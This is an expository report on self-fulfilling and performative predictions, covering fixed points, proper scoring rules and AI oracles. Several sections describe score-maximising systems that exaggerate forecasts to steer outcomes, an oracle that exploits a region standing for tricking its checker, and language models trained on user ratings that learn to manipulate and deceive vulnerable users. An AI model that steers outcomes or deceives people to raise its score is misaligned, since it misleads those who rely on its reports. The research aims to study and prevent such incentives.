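# Choosing among self-fulfilling predictions: how one of several self-consistent answers gets selected

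## Why several different predictions can each come true

A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the event it describes. A published forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can bring the bank down. A reassuring forecast for the same bank might persuade them to leave their money in. Either forecast would then come true, and the forecaster could not choose between them by studying the bank's accounts further. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about such predictions since at least the 1920s. Computer scientists took up the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts. The subject also matters to people who design AI oracles, which are systems meant only to answer questions, not to pursue goals.

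Much of the older work is about whether any forecast can stay true once people react to it. Often several can. Whatever then determines which of them the forecaster makes is called a selection rule. It may be a score the forecaster wants to maximise, a training process, a person's deliberation, random noise or a rule that somebody wrote in advance.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers look at the figure before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the announced probability and f(p) for the probability that a run happens once the newspaper has announced p. The function f is the response function, and in this example it has the form

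f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is still right after publication when f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point, and this report also calls it "self-consistent" or "self-fulfilling". The product in the formula is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper has exactly three correct forecasts to choose from.

| Announced probability p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
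|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a run f(p) | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.476 | 0.6 | 0.718 | 0.9 | 0.946 |

Announcing a risk of 0.3 overstates the danger, and announcing 0.7 slightly understates it. One plausible reading of the curve is that an extra percentage point of announced risk leads few depositors to withdraw when the risk is low. It leads many to withdraw in the middle range, because each also fears the others' withdrawals, and few near the top, because almost everyone who is going to run is already running.

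The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether a small error in the forecast shrinks or grows. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.11, which is 0.01 above the lowest fixed point. The slope there is 0.4, so the probability of a run is about 0.104, and correcting the forecast to 0.104 moves it closer to 0.1. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink there too, though more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so announcing 0.61 produces a probability of about 0.612, and correcting the forecast to match moves it further from 0.6. So 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting fixed points, and 0.6 is a repelling one. Repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. These two ranges are called basins of attraction.

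The function f covers only the cases in which the newspaper announces something. The baseline is the probability when it announces nothing, and the original example doesn't give one. Suppose the baseline is 0.4. An analyst who privately puts the risk at 0.4 is then right, as long as she tells nobody. If she publishes the figure, depositors are somewhat reassured and the probability drops to 0.355, so 0.4 is not one of the three forecasts that would come true if published.

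### The dispute over public prediction

This gap between private and public forecasts is central to an old argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In a 1928 thesis, Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He argued that a forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so made the forecast invalid. He thought this set predictions about society apart from predictions about nature. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

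Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described forecasts that come true because people believe them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells the story of the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour that it was insolvent reached enough depositors. Their withdrawals then made it insolvent. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits Merton with coining the term and describes the bank story as a fictitious parable that he applied mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers after the First World War took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists saw their belief confirmed. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries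 where unions had since admitted Black workers. The comparison is loose, since those industries may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows two opposite beliefs about the same people, each leading to the behaviour that confirmed it.

Merton's definition requires the prophecy to be false at the start. This sounds odd in the language of fixed points, because a self-fulfilling prophecy is accurate once people believe it. Merton was comparing the prophecy with what would have happened without it. In his example, the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. He also saw that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right, and he called the result a "reign of error".

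The replies to Morgenstern came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. In a separate paper, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome. They asked whether some forecast equals the outcome it causes, and showed that one does whenever the predicted quantity has a lower and an upper bound and the response function is continuous (has no jumps).

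Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The forecast p runs along the bottom of the square, the outcome f(p) runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The outcome that follows a forecast of 0 can be anywhere on the left edge, and the outcome that follows a forecast of 1 can be anywhere on the right edge. Any unbroken pencil line that joins these two points and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. In algebraic terms, the difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. For the bank, the difference is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes at once.

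Morgenstern's inference therefore fails. When a forecast influences its target, the number that would have been correct if kept private will usually be wrong once published, as 0.4 is for the bank. It does not follow that every published number will be wrong.

The theorem's logic is sound, so critics have questioned its assumptions. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) collects their examples. In a mayoral election with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so no continuous function can describe it. Voters read rounded figures and react in steps. Shoppers resist a price of $40 much more than one of $39.99. Henshel even suggested that the theorem might be logically flawless but not apply to any real case.

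These objections have less force against forecasts of a probability. A candidate's share of ten votes can only change in steps of a tenth, but her chance of winning can be any number from 0 to 1. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, f can also average over whatever the forecaster is unsure about. If the forecaster doesn't know exactly which figure would change the crowd's mind, the average over the possible figures will often be smooth, even though each possible reaction has a jump.

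Finding the correct forecast is a harder problem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In richer models, a correct forecast may not even exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of general exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 papers refuted Morgenstern's claim that correct prediction is impossible in principle, but much of his pessimism about prediction in practice still holds.

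### How many forecasts can be right

The pencil argument yields at least one crossing and sets no upper limit. What decides the number is how strongly people react.

Suppose a and b are two different fixed points. Then f(a) − f(b) = a − b, so moving the forecast from b to a moves the outcome by the same amount. This cannot happen if the absolute value of f's slope is everywhere below some number L < 1, because the outcome then always moves by less than the forecast does. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one fixed point under that condition, and repeated re-prediction converges to it from any starting forecast.

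The same argument in reverse explains how several forecasts can each be correct. The average slope of f between two neighbouring fixed points is exactly 1. The bank's curve has a slope of only 0.4 at p = 0.1, so it must be steeper than 1 somewhere before p = 0.6. Its slope peaks at 1.245 near p = 0.53. Over some range, then, an extra percentage point of announced risk must add more than a percentage point of real risk.

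A steep curve alone does not guarantee several fixed points. A slightly better supply of cash might lower the bank's whole curve by 0.03 without changing its slope anywhere. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the original curve rises at most about 0.022 above the diagonal, so the lowered curve stays below the diagonal there. The two upper fixed points disappear, leaving only one, at about 0.056.

Alfred Tarski's theorem implies that a response function f has a lowest and a highest fixed point, even if it has jumps, as long as it never decreases, meaning that a higher announced probability never makes the event less likely. The highest fixed point is the supremum (the least upper bound) of all p with f(p) ≥ p. Let s be this number. Every p in the set satisfies p ≤ f(p) ≤ f(s), so s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), so f(s) is also in the set and cannot exceed s. Hence f(s) = s. The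 same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the lowest fixed point is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of all p with f(p) ≤ p.

For the bank, f(p) ≥ p holds from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.6 to 0.9, so the highest fixed point is 0.9. The same procedure from below gives 0.1 as the lowest. (Strictly, the bank's f falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point between p = 0 and p = 0.007, but it increases everywhere above that and no fixed point lies so low, so the conclusion stands.) Tarski's theorem also resolves part of the objection about rounding. When a crowd follows the forecast, its reaction can only jump upward, and upward jumps always leave at least one self-consistent answer.

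Palacio-Vera uses the term "trackers" for the members of such a crowd, who do what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do. His example of trackers is a bank run, and his example of hermits is a traffic jam. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, he finds, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not, and the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. In the extreme case, the public matches its behaviour to the forecast exactly, so f(p) = p for every p. Any number the forecaster publishes then comes true, so its success is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the bank.

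### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton set aside the opposite phenomenon, which he called "suicidal prophecy". In the standard example, which Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

In a self-defeating case, f slopes downward. For example, if a higher published risk of a run makes the central bank more likely to step in, we might have f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0 leaves the risk at 0.8, and a forecast of 1 cuts it to 0.2. Only a forecast of 0.5 comes true once published. Any continuous decreasing f has just one such forecast, because its graph can cross the rising diagonal only once. Continuous self-defeating reactions can make the correct forecast hard to find, but they never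 create several correct forecasts to select from.

Jumps are more dangerous here because the curve can leap over the diagonal, leaving no fixed point. If the central bank guarantees all deposits as soon as the forecast reaches 0.5, and the risk is 0.7 without the guarantee and 0.1 with it, then every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every forecast from 0.5 upwards is too high. Harel adds two harder cases. In one, people deliberately try to falsify the forecast, as Holmes does. In the other, they respond with something new, so nobody could have written down f beforehand. For example, astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, and an engineer who would otherwise never have tried invents a way to stop it. Harel concedes that invention also upsets unpublished forecasts, so the difficulty isn't limited to predictions that people react to, although a prediction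 can prompt the invention.

A forecaster who randomises can, in a sense, get round the jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, starts from online forecasting algorithms that remain calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to defeat them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. He converts such an algorithm's output into a single randomised forecaster, whose calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The method requires outcomes to lie within a bounded range, but it does not require continuity.

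Suppose that, over a long series of banks like the one with the deposit guarantee, the newspaper announces 0.49 in two cases out of three and 0.50 in the third. Runs then happen in half of all cases, which matches the forecasts when they are rounded to the nearest ten per cent. But each announcement is far off, since the true risk is 0.7 after an announcement of 0.49 and 0.1 after an announcement of 0.50. Perdomo makes a similar point more generally, that forecasts can pass every calibration test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

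### Scoring a forecast, and three meanings of "stable"

To reward a forecaster for accuracy one needs a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. Write S(p, q) for the average score of someone who reports p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so that nobody does better on average than by reporting the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A common example is the quadratic score. For an event with two outcomes it pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not, and averaging the two gives

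S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The middle term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the last term is the penalty for misreporting. With q fixed at 0.4, an honest report of 0.4 earns 0.52 on average, a report of 0.5 earns 0.50 and a report of 0.1 earns 0.34.

All this assumes that the report does not affect q. When people react to the report, q becomes f(p) and the middle term also changes with the report, so a forecaster seeking a high score has a reason to care which outcome occurs. Success can then be defined in two ways. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score counting its own influence, so that it maximises S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other report would have a higher expected score with the true probability held at f(p*). Oesterheld and colleagues observe that under a strictly proper rule the best report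 is the true probability, so a probability forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, p* = f(p*).

The term "performatively stable" is misleading, because "stable" suggests something that returns to its place after a push. A prediction is performatively stable if it comes true when it is made, so all three of the bank's fixed points qualify, including 0.6, which repels nearby predictions. Whether a fixed point attracts or repels depends on the slope of f, and this matters for any method that reaches its answer by repeated retraining.

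"Robust" is a better word than "stable" for a selection rule that gives nearly the same answer when the response function changes a little. When the bank's curve is again lowered by 0.03, the answer from the rule of announcing the lowest fixed point moves from 0.1 to about 0.056. The answer from the rule of announcing the highest drops from 0.9 to the same 0.056, because that is the only fixed point left. The second rule is therefore not robust, even though 0.9 was an attracting fixed point and performatively stable.

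### Three separate questions

If the newspaper announces 0.9, the probability of a run becomes 0.9, so the answer is self-consistent and readers can rely on it when they decide what to do. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt self-consistency as their standard of honesty because readers could conclude nothing from a report that might be arbitrarily far from the truth. But they want more than self-consistency. They think a very capable oracle should ideally not consider influencing the world at all, or failing that, should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

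The newspaper could have announced 0.1, another self-consistent answer, which would have been just as accurate and made a run nine times less likely. Records collected after the event cannot show which answer to choose, because the announcement influenced what happened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never count against the forecast, even though a better one may exist.

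The same prediction can be selected in different ways. One newspaper might print 0.9 because its system was retrained many times from a pessimistic first guess, and another because its owner had bet against the bank. Both predictions are equally accurate, but the owner is responsible for choosing 0.9, while the first newspaper's number depends on a starting value that perhaps nobody thought about. At Merton's bank there was no forecaster, only a rumour that enough depositors believed.

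## Choosing the answer that earns the best score

The newspaper could pay its AI system for accuracy and let it publish whichever forecast earns the most. The payment formula would then decide which forecast the public reads. Stuart Armstrong, who has designed several kinds of AI oracle, built a toy problem that shows what to expect. An oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the announcement influences a number y that follows. The oracle tries to minimise its loss, (x − y)². The outcome y varies at random around an average f(x), with standard deviation g(x), so the expected loss is

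(x − f(x))² + g(x)².

The first term measures how far the answer is from the average outcome it leads to. The second measures how noisy that outcome is. Armstrong's curve has fixed points at −2 and 4, where the first term is zero. The standard deviation is 1 at −2 and 4 at 4, so the two correct answers have losses of 1 and 16. At −2.5 there is no noise. The average outcome there is −3, so the answer is wrong by 0.5 every time, but its loss is only 0.25. An oracle that minimises expected loss therefore rejects both correct answers and gives one that it predicts will be wrong.

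The answer such an oracle settles on depends on how many answers it can try. Armstrong let one version test the eleven whole numbers for 1,000 turns and then repeat the best of them for another 9,000. Over 1,000 runs, it chose −2 about half the time and −3 the other half, because both have an expected loss of 1 and chance in the test phase determined which looked better. A second version could choose among 101 values spaced 0.1 apart, including −2.5. But Armstrong had also set the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent cheating, such as tricking the person who checks the answer. The second version found this region and announced 2.5 from then on.

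An oracle that minimises its loss in this way gives the performatively optimal answer. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that such an answer need not be the best one for the data it produces. A forecaster who announced −2.5, saw −3 and treated the data as fixed would switch to −3. But announcing −3 leads to −4, and the loss rises to 1.

The same gap appears in models that predict people's behaviour. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) uses a loan example in which an applicant repays with probability ½ + μX + εθX. X is a feature of the applicant, μ is the feature's effect apart from any prediction, θ is the effect that the lender's model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences repayment. Suppose X is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest, μ is 0.1, ε is 0.25, and the lender minimises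 squared error. The performatively stable model predicts repayment rates of 63.3 and 36.7 per cent, and the actual rates match. The performatively optimal model predicts 70 and 30 per cent, but the actual rates are 65 and 35. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the lender widens it and lowers its average squared error from 0.2322 to 0.2300.

### The bank under a quadratic score

For any number of outcomes, the expected quadratic score from the previous section is 2p·q − |p|². Here p is the list of announced probabilities, q is the list of actual ones, p·q is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |p|² is the sum of the squares of the announced probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues give the bank's response function but do not score forecasts on it, so the figures in this table are new calculations that apply this score to their function.

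| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score, and the formula doesn't depend on whether a run is good or bad. If the system could announce only correct forecasts, something other than the score would have to break the tie.

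A system that may announce any probability scores higher still by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement raises the actual probability to 0.946, which makes the outcome easier to predict than at 0.9. The score's deduction for uncertainty falls from 0.18 to 0.102, and the penalty for overstating the risk is only 0.006. A reassuring forecast can earn at most 0.844, by announcing about 0.031. The score-maximising system therefore frightens depositors with a forecast that overstates the probability of a run.

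It does so by a narrow margin. Suppose a slightly better supply of cash lowers the whole curve by 0.013. All three fixed points remain but shift slightly. Announcing 1 now earns 0.866, however, while announcing about 0.03 earns 0.868. The best report jumps from one end of the scale to the other, and the actual probability of a run drops from 0.946 to about 0.07. Choosing by score is therefore not robust here, because a change of little more than one percentage point, too small for the newspaper to measure reliably, determines whether the bank probably fails or probably survives.

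The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Developers train large language models on its negative, the cross-entropy loss. A forecast of 1 is never the best report when the event might not happen, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. On the bank's curve, the best report is about 0.973, which makes the probability of a run about 0.937. This exaggerates the risk less than the best report under the quadratic score does, but the system still chooses a forecast that makes a run likely.

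### Why a correct answer almost never wins

A general formula for scoring rules explains these results. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, by which a rule is strictly proper exactly when it has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat or straight stretches) and g is its slope. For a fixed report p, the right-hand side is the straight line that touches the bowl at p. A line that touches a bowl lies below it everywhere else, so when the true probability is q, no report earns more than G(q), and only the honest one earns that much.

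Now let the true probability depend on the report, so that q = f(p). A small increase in the report changes the expected score at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term pulls the report towards accuracy. The second is the gain or loss from moving the event. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second is zero too. That requires either a public that does not react to small changes in the forecast or a bowl that is level at exactly that probability, and the quadratic score's bowl is level only at one half. At the bank's three fixed points, the expected score changes at rates of −0.64, 0.49 and 1.02 as the report rises, so the forecaster can raise it by reporting slightly less than 0.1 at the first, or slightly more than 0.6 and 0.9 at the other two. The penalty for a small misreport grows with its square, while the gain from moving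 the event grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough misreport in the right direction nearly always raises the expected score.

The problem remains even when only one answer is correct. Suppose f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. Only 0.6 comes true once announced, and repeated correction leads there from any starting point. But under the quadratic score, announcing 0.6 earns 0.52, while announcing 1 earns 0.92 because the event then has a probability of 0.96. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, every strictly proper rule fails in this way for some response function. Their proof starts from a public that copies the forecast exactly, so every announcement comes true. Since G is bowl-shaped, some other announcement p′ scores higher than the chosen fixed point p*. They then tilt the response function slightly so that p* becomes the only correct forecast.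 The scores also change only slightly, so p′ still scores higher.

They also show that such cases are the norm. They draw f at random from a family of smooth functions in which no exact combination of value and slope has positive probability. With probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is performatively optimal under any twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule. An honest forecast would be optimal only by coincidence, for example if the randomly drawn curve crossed the diagonal exactly where it is level. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, and it gives no indication of how large the errors are.

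### How wrong the best answer can be

For two outcomes, the equation above implies that an optimal report p strictly between 0 and 1 has error p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p). Under the quadratic score, this error is f′(p)(p − ½), so it grows with the public's sensitivity, f′(p), and with the report's distance from one half. If f is nowhere steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score.

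Even a weak influence can produce a noticeable error. Suppose an event's only self-consistent probability is 5/6, and the public's reaction raises its probability by a quarter of a percentage point for each percentage point of announced risk. The best report under the quadratic score is then 1, but the event happens with probability 0.875. This error of 0.125 is the largest that the bound allows. In simulations of straight-line response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues find that both bounds are tight for slopes up to one half. On steeper lines the largest error shrinks, because the public follows the announcement more closely and the report cannot go beyond 0 or 1.

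A report with a small error can still be far from any correct report. When L is below 1, the distance from the optimal report to the unique fixed point is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L, and this maximum grows without limit as L approaches 1. In the example with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, announcing 1 is wrong by only 0.04 but is 0.4 away from the correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule prevents this, and that the gap can be almost the whole scale. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that the stable point approximates the optimal one well under certain assumptions. Such assumptions fail when the public nearly copies the forecast.

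To see what happens with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions over five outcomes. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes and analysed the other 948. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five actual ones. The best report had a mean error of 0.100, and the middle half of the runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138. The best report's mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Error correlated more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the public's reaction (0.31). A forecaster had more to gain by exaggerating the correct forecast when it was already lopsided.

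These are toy functions, and real reactions to forecasts may be much weaker or less regular. A linear response function almost always has just one fixed point, so the runs measure only how far a score-maximiser departs from a correct answer, but not how it chooses among several.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether the threat of an audit would keep a forecaster honest. In the first model, the event's probability moves towards the announcement. If its original value is p and the forecaster announces r, it becomes αr + (1 − α)p. In the second, an extreme announcement pulls the probability back towards one half, as when voters stay at home because a forecaster has called the election. In both models, the audit imposes an expected penalty that grows with the distance between r and p. Chan proved that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal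 in either model, however large the penalty, unless p is 0, ½ or 1.

In the drift model with a quadratic score, the best report is

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

where k measures the audit cost, provided that the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.6, α = 0.25 and no audits, the expert announces 0.65. Setting k to 2 reduces this to about 0.617, and higher costs bring it closer to 0.6 without ever reaching it. In the pull-back model Chan's calculations show the opposite bias, towards reports less extreme than the truth.

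Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. This makes honesty optimal only if the auditor can tell how far the announcement was from the truth, which is what the newspaper wanted the forecaster to find out. Chan adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm, and that experts also need a reason to learn the true probability. The proposal also uses a different standard of honesty from that of Oesterheld and colleagues, because Chan counts any departure from the original probability as manipulation. With the bank's baseline at 0.4, the proposal would lead the expert to announce 0.4, which stops being true once depositors read it.

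### Repairing the score

The error depends on the ratio g(p)/g′(p), so one repair is to choose a bowl whose slope changes very fast relative to its size. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential. With G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the rule becomes

S(p, q) = e^(Kp)(q − p + 1/K).

If f is nowhere steeper than L, the error of the best report is at most L/K, so increasing K can make the error arbitrarily small. The bank's curve has a maximum slope of 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error below 0.01. The system then announces about 0.913, and the probability of the run is about 0.908.

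So the forecast is now nearly honest, but it is also nearly the worst of the three for the bank, because of the same convexity that made the rule proper. At a fixed point the penalty for inaccuracy is zero, so the score is G(p). The middle fixed point, 0.6, is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9, with weights of ⅜ and ⅝. A strictly convex function is lower at an average of points than the average of its values at those points, so G(0.6) is less than ⅜G(0.1) + ⅝G(0.9), and at least one of the outer fixed points must score higher than the middle one. This holds for every strictly proper rule. With more than two outcomes, the same argument shows that a fixed point that is a weighted average of others can't have the best score.

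Which of the two outer points scores best depends on the shape of the bowl. The quadratic one is symmetrical about one half, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie. The exponential one rises all the way, so the highest fixed point scores best if p is the probability of a run. If the designer lists "no run" as the first outcome and applies the same formula to its probability, the system instead announces a run risk of about 0.095, and the actual risk is about 0.098. So the order in which the designer lists the two outcomes determines whether the newspaper starts a panic. A designer who knew this could choose the order that protects the bank, but otherwise the choice would be accidental.

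Under the repaired rule, a nearly honest report can also be far from any fixed point if the curve passes close to the diagonal without touching it. Lowering the bank's curve by 0.03, as in the previous section, leaves it with only one fixed point, at about 0.056. With "run" listed first and K = 125, the best report is about 0.775, and the run then has a probability of about 0.767. This forecast meets the promised accuracy of 0.01, even though the only exactly correct forecast is that a run is unlikely.

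The repair makes the incentives very uneven. With K = 125, an honest forecast of 0.9 earns e^100 times as much as an honest forecast of 0.1, a factor of more than 10^43. The penalty for misreporting by a given amount is about a billion times as large near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody could sensibly offer a human expert millions of dollars in one part of the scale and a few cents in another, and that an AI system trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the incentives are tiny. The researchers also prove that any rule that guarantees an error below ε must have incentives that vary by a factor growing exponentially in 1/ε, even within the middle of the scale.

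With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule of this kind can make the error arbitrarily small. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and contour lines of G join honest forecasts that earn equal scores. G rises most steeply at right angles to a contour, so a forecaster who misreports along the contour loses very little score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a public that responds to this misreport by shifting the actual probabilities toward higher values of G, which raises the score by more than the misreport lowers it. With two outcomes there is no contour to move along, which is why the exponential rule works there. The unavoidable error shrinks in proportion as the public becomes less sensitive, and the constant in their proof is small, about 0.013. A rule with errors small enough for practical use might still exist.

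Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, take the score apart instead. Under any proper rule the expected loss splits, as it does under the quadratic score, into a part for uncertainty (the entropy) and a part for misreporting (the divergence). The incentive to steer comes from the entropy, so they propose to score the divergence alone. One outcome isn't enough to estimate it. With n outcomes that all followed the same forecast p, of which a share m were runs, the quantity

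(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

has exactly the right average, for any n of at least 2. A forecaster who minimises it on average can do no better than to announce a correct forecast, if one exists. This does not contradict the impossibility result for three outcomes, because a score based on several outcomes together is not a scoring rule in the ordinary sense.

With this repair, however, all three of the bank's fixed points (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) have a divergence of zero. The forecaster loses its reason to lie but has no reason to choose one correct forecast over another. The repair also needs at least two comparable banks that receive the same forecast, and a bank cannot be used for a second trial once its depositors have fled. Other proposals give up maximising a single forecaster's score. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, and stop-gradient training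 adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome as given.

### Whether learning systems find these gains

The theorems describe a forecaster that knows how the public will react and fully exploits this, but a trained system may not do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if influencing the data would improve performance, revealed if a given learner would discover this with enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner acts on it. The paper includes very simple tests in which a learner can gain by changing its own future data, although its designers intend it to ignore that option.

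In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. If it ignores its effect on later rounds, its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its current error, learned to predict zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted the first number less accurately to make the second easier. The measure of success was the same, but selection could favour learners whose earlier predictions had made their later ones easy.

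The second test is a game that the learner plays against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The designers told the learner to value only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes did too, even without any selection among learners. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so rounds in which it cooperated tended to follow earlier cooperation and therefore to score well. As a result, it attributed the reward from the earlier action to the current one.

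Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the gain by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next to arrive. In most of the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. It failed in their third experiment, a simulated news service whose readers grow more interested in topics they see and leave if they dislike what they are shown. In that experiment, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but also changed the readership and its interests faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity. Because the simulated readers were designed to change, the experiment is not evidence of how much real news services change their audiences, but it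 does show that changing the training method can reveal a previously harmless incentive.

Later work studies systems closer to real products than toy learners. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained to do well over a long horizon have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes predicting these shifts from past user data before deployment and penalising those outside a range that the designers regard as safe. Its tests were also simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving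 properly with everyone else. The models were trained to maximise approval, not forecasting accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test the bank's problem directly. But it does show that current training methods can teach a model to influence people in ways that raise its ratings, even when this works on very few of them.

Accuracy can rise without any optimisation. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game where they took either one box or two, and an AI system predicted which. The system's policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the players adapted to it. The rise came from one of the system's two versions, which always predicted two boxes. A developer who compared the versions by accuracy would have kept that one and might have credited it with insight into people.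 *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a predictor with no goals of its own, warns against this kind of comparison because choosing among saved versions of a model, or among its outputs, by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world.

### The case for predictable outcomes

One defence of a score-maximising oracle is that predictable outcomes are useful. A reader who learns that a run has a probability of 0.946 can plan more confidently than one who learns that it has a probability of 0.6. The defence also has some mathematical support. Suppose a forecaster gives a run a probability of 0.5, and could find out by careful research whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.9. Under the quadratic score, the research would raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.82. The bowl shape of G creates this reward for research. A rule with a flat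 G would give an honest forecaster the same expected score whatever the truth was, and it would not be strictly proper.

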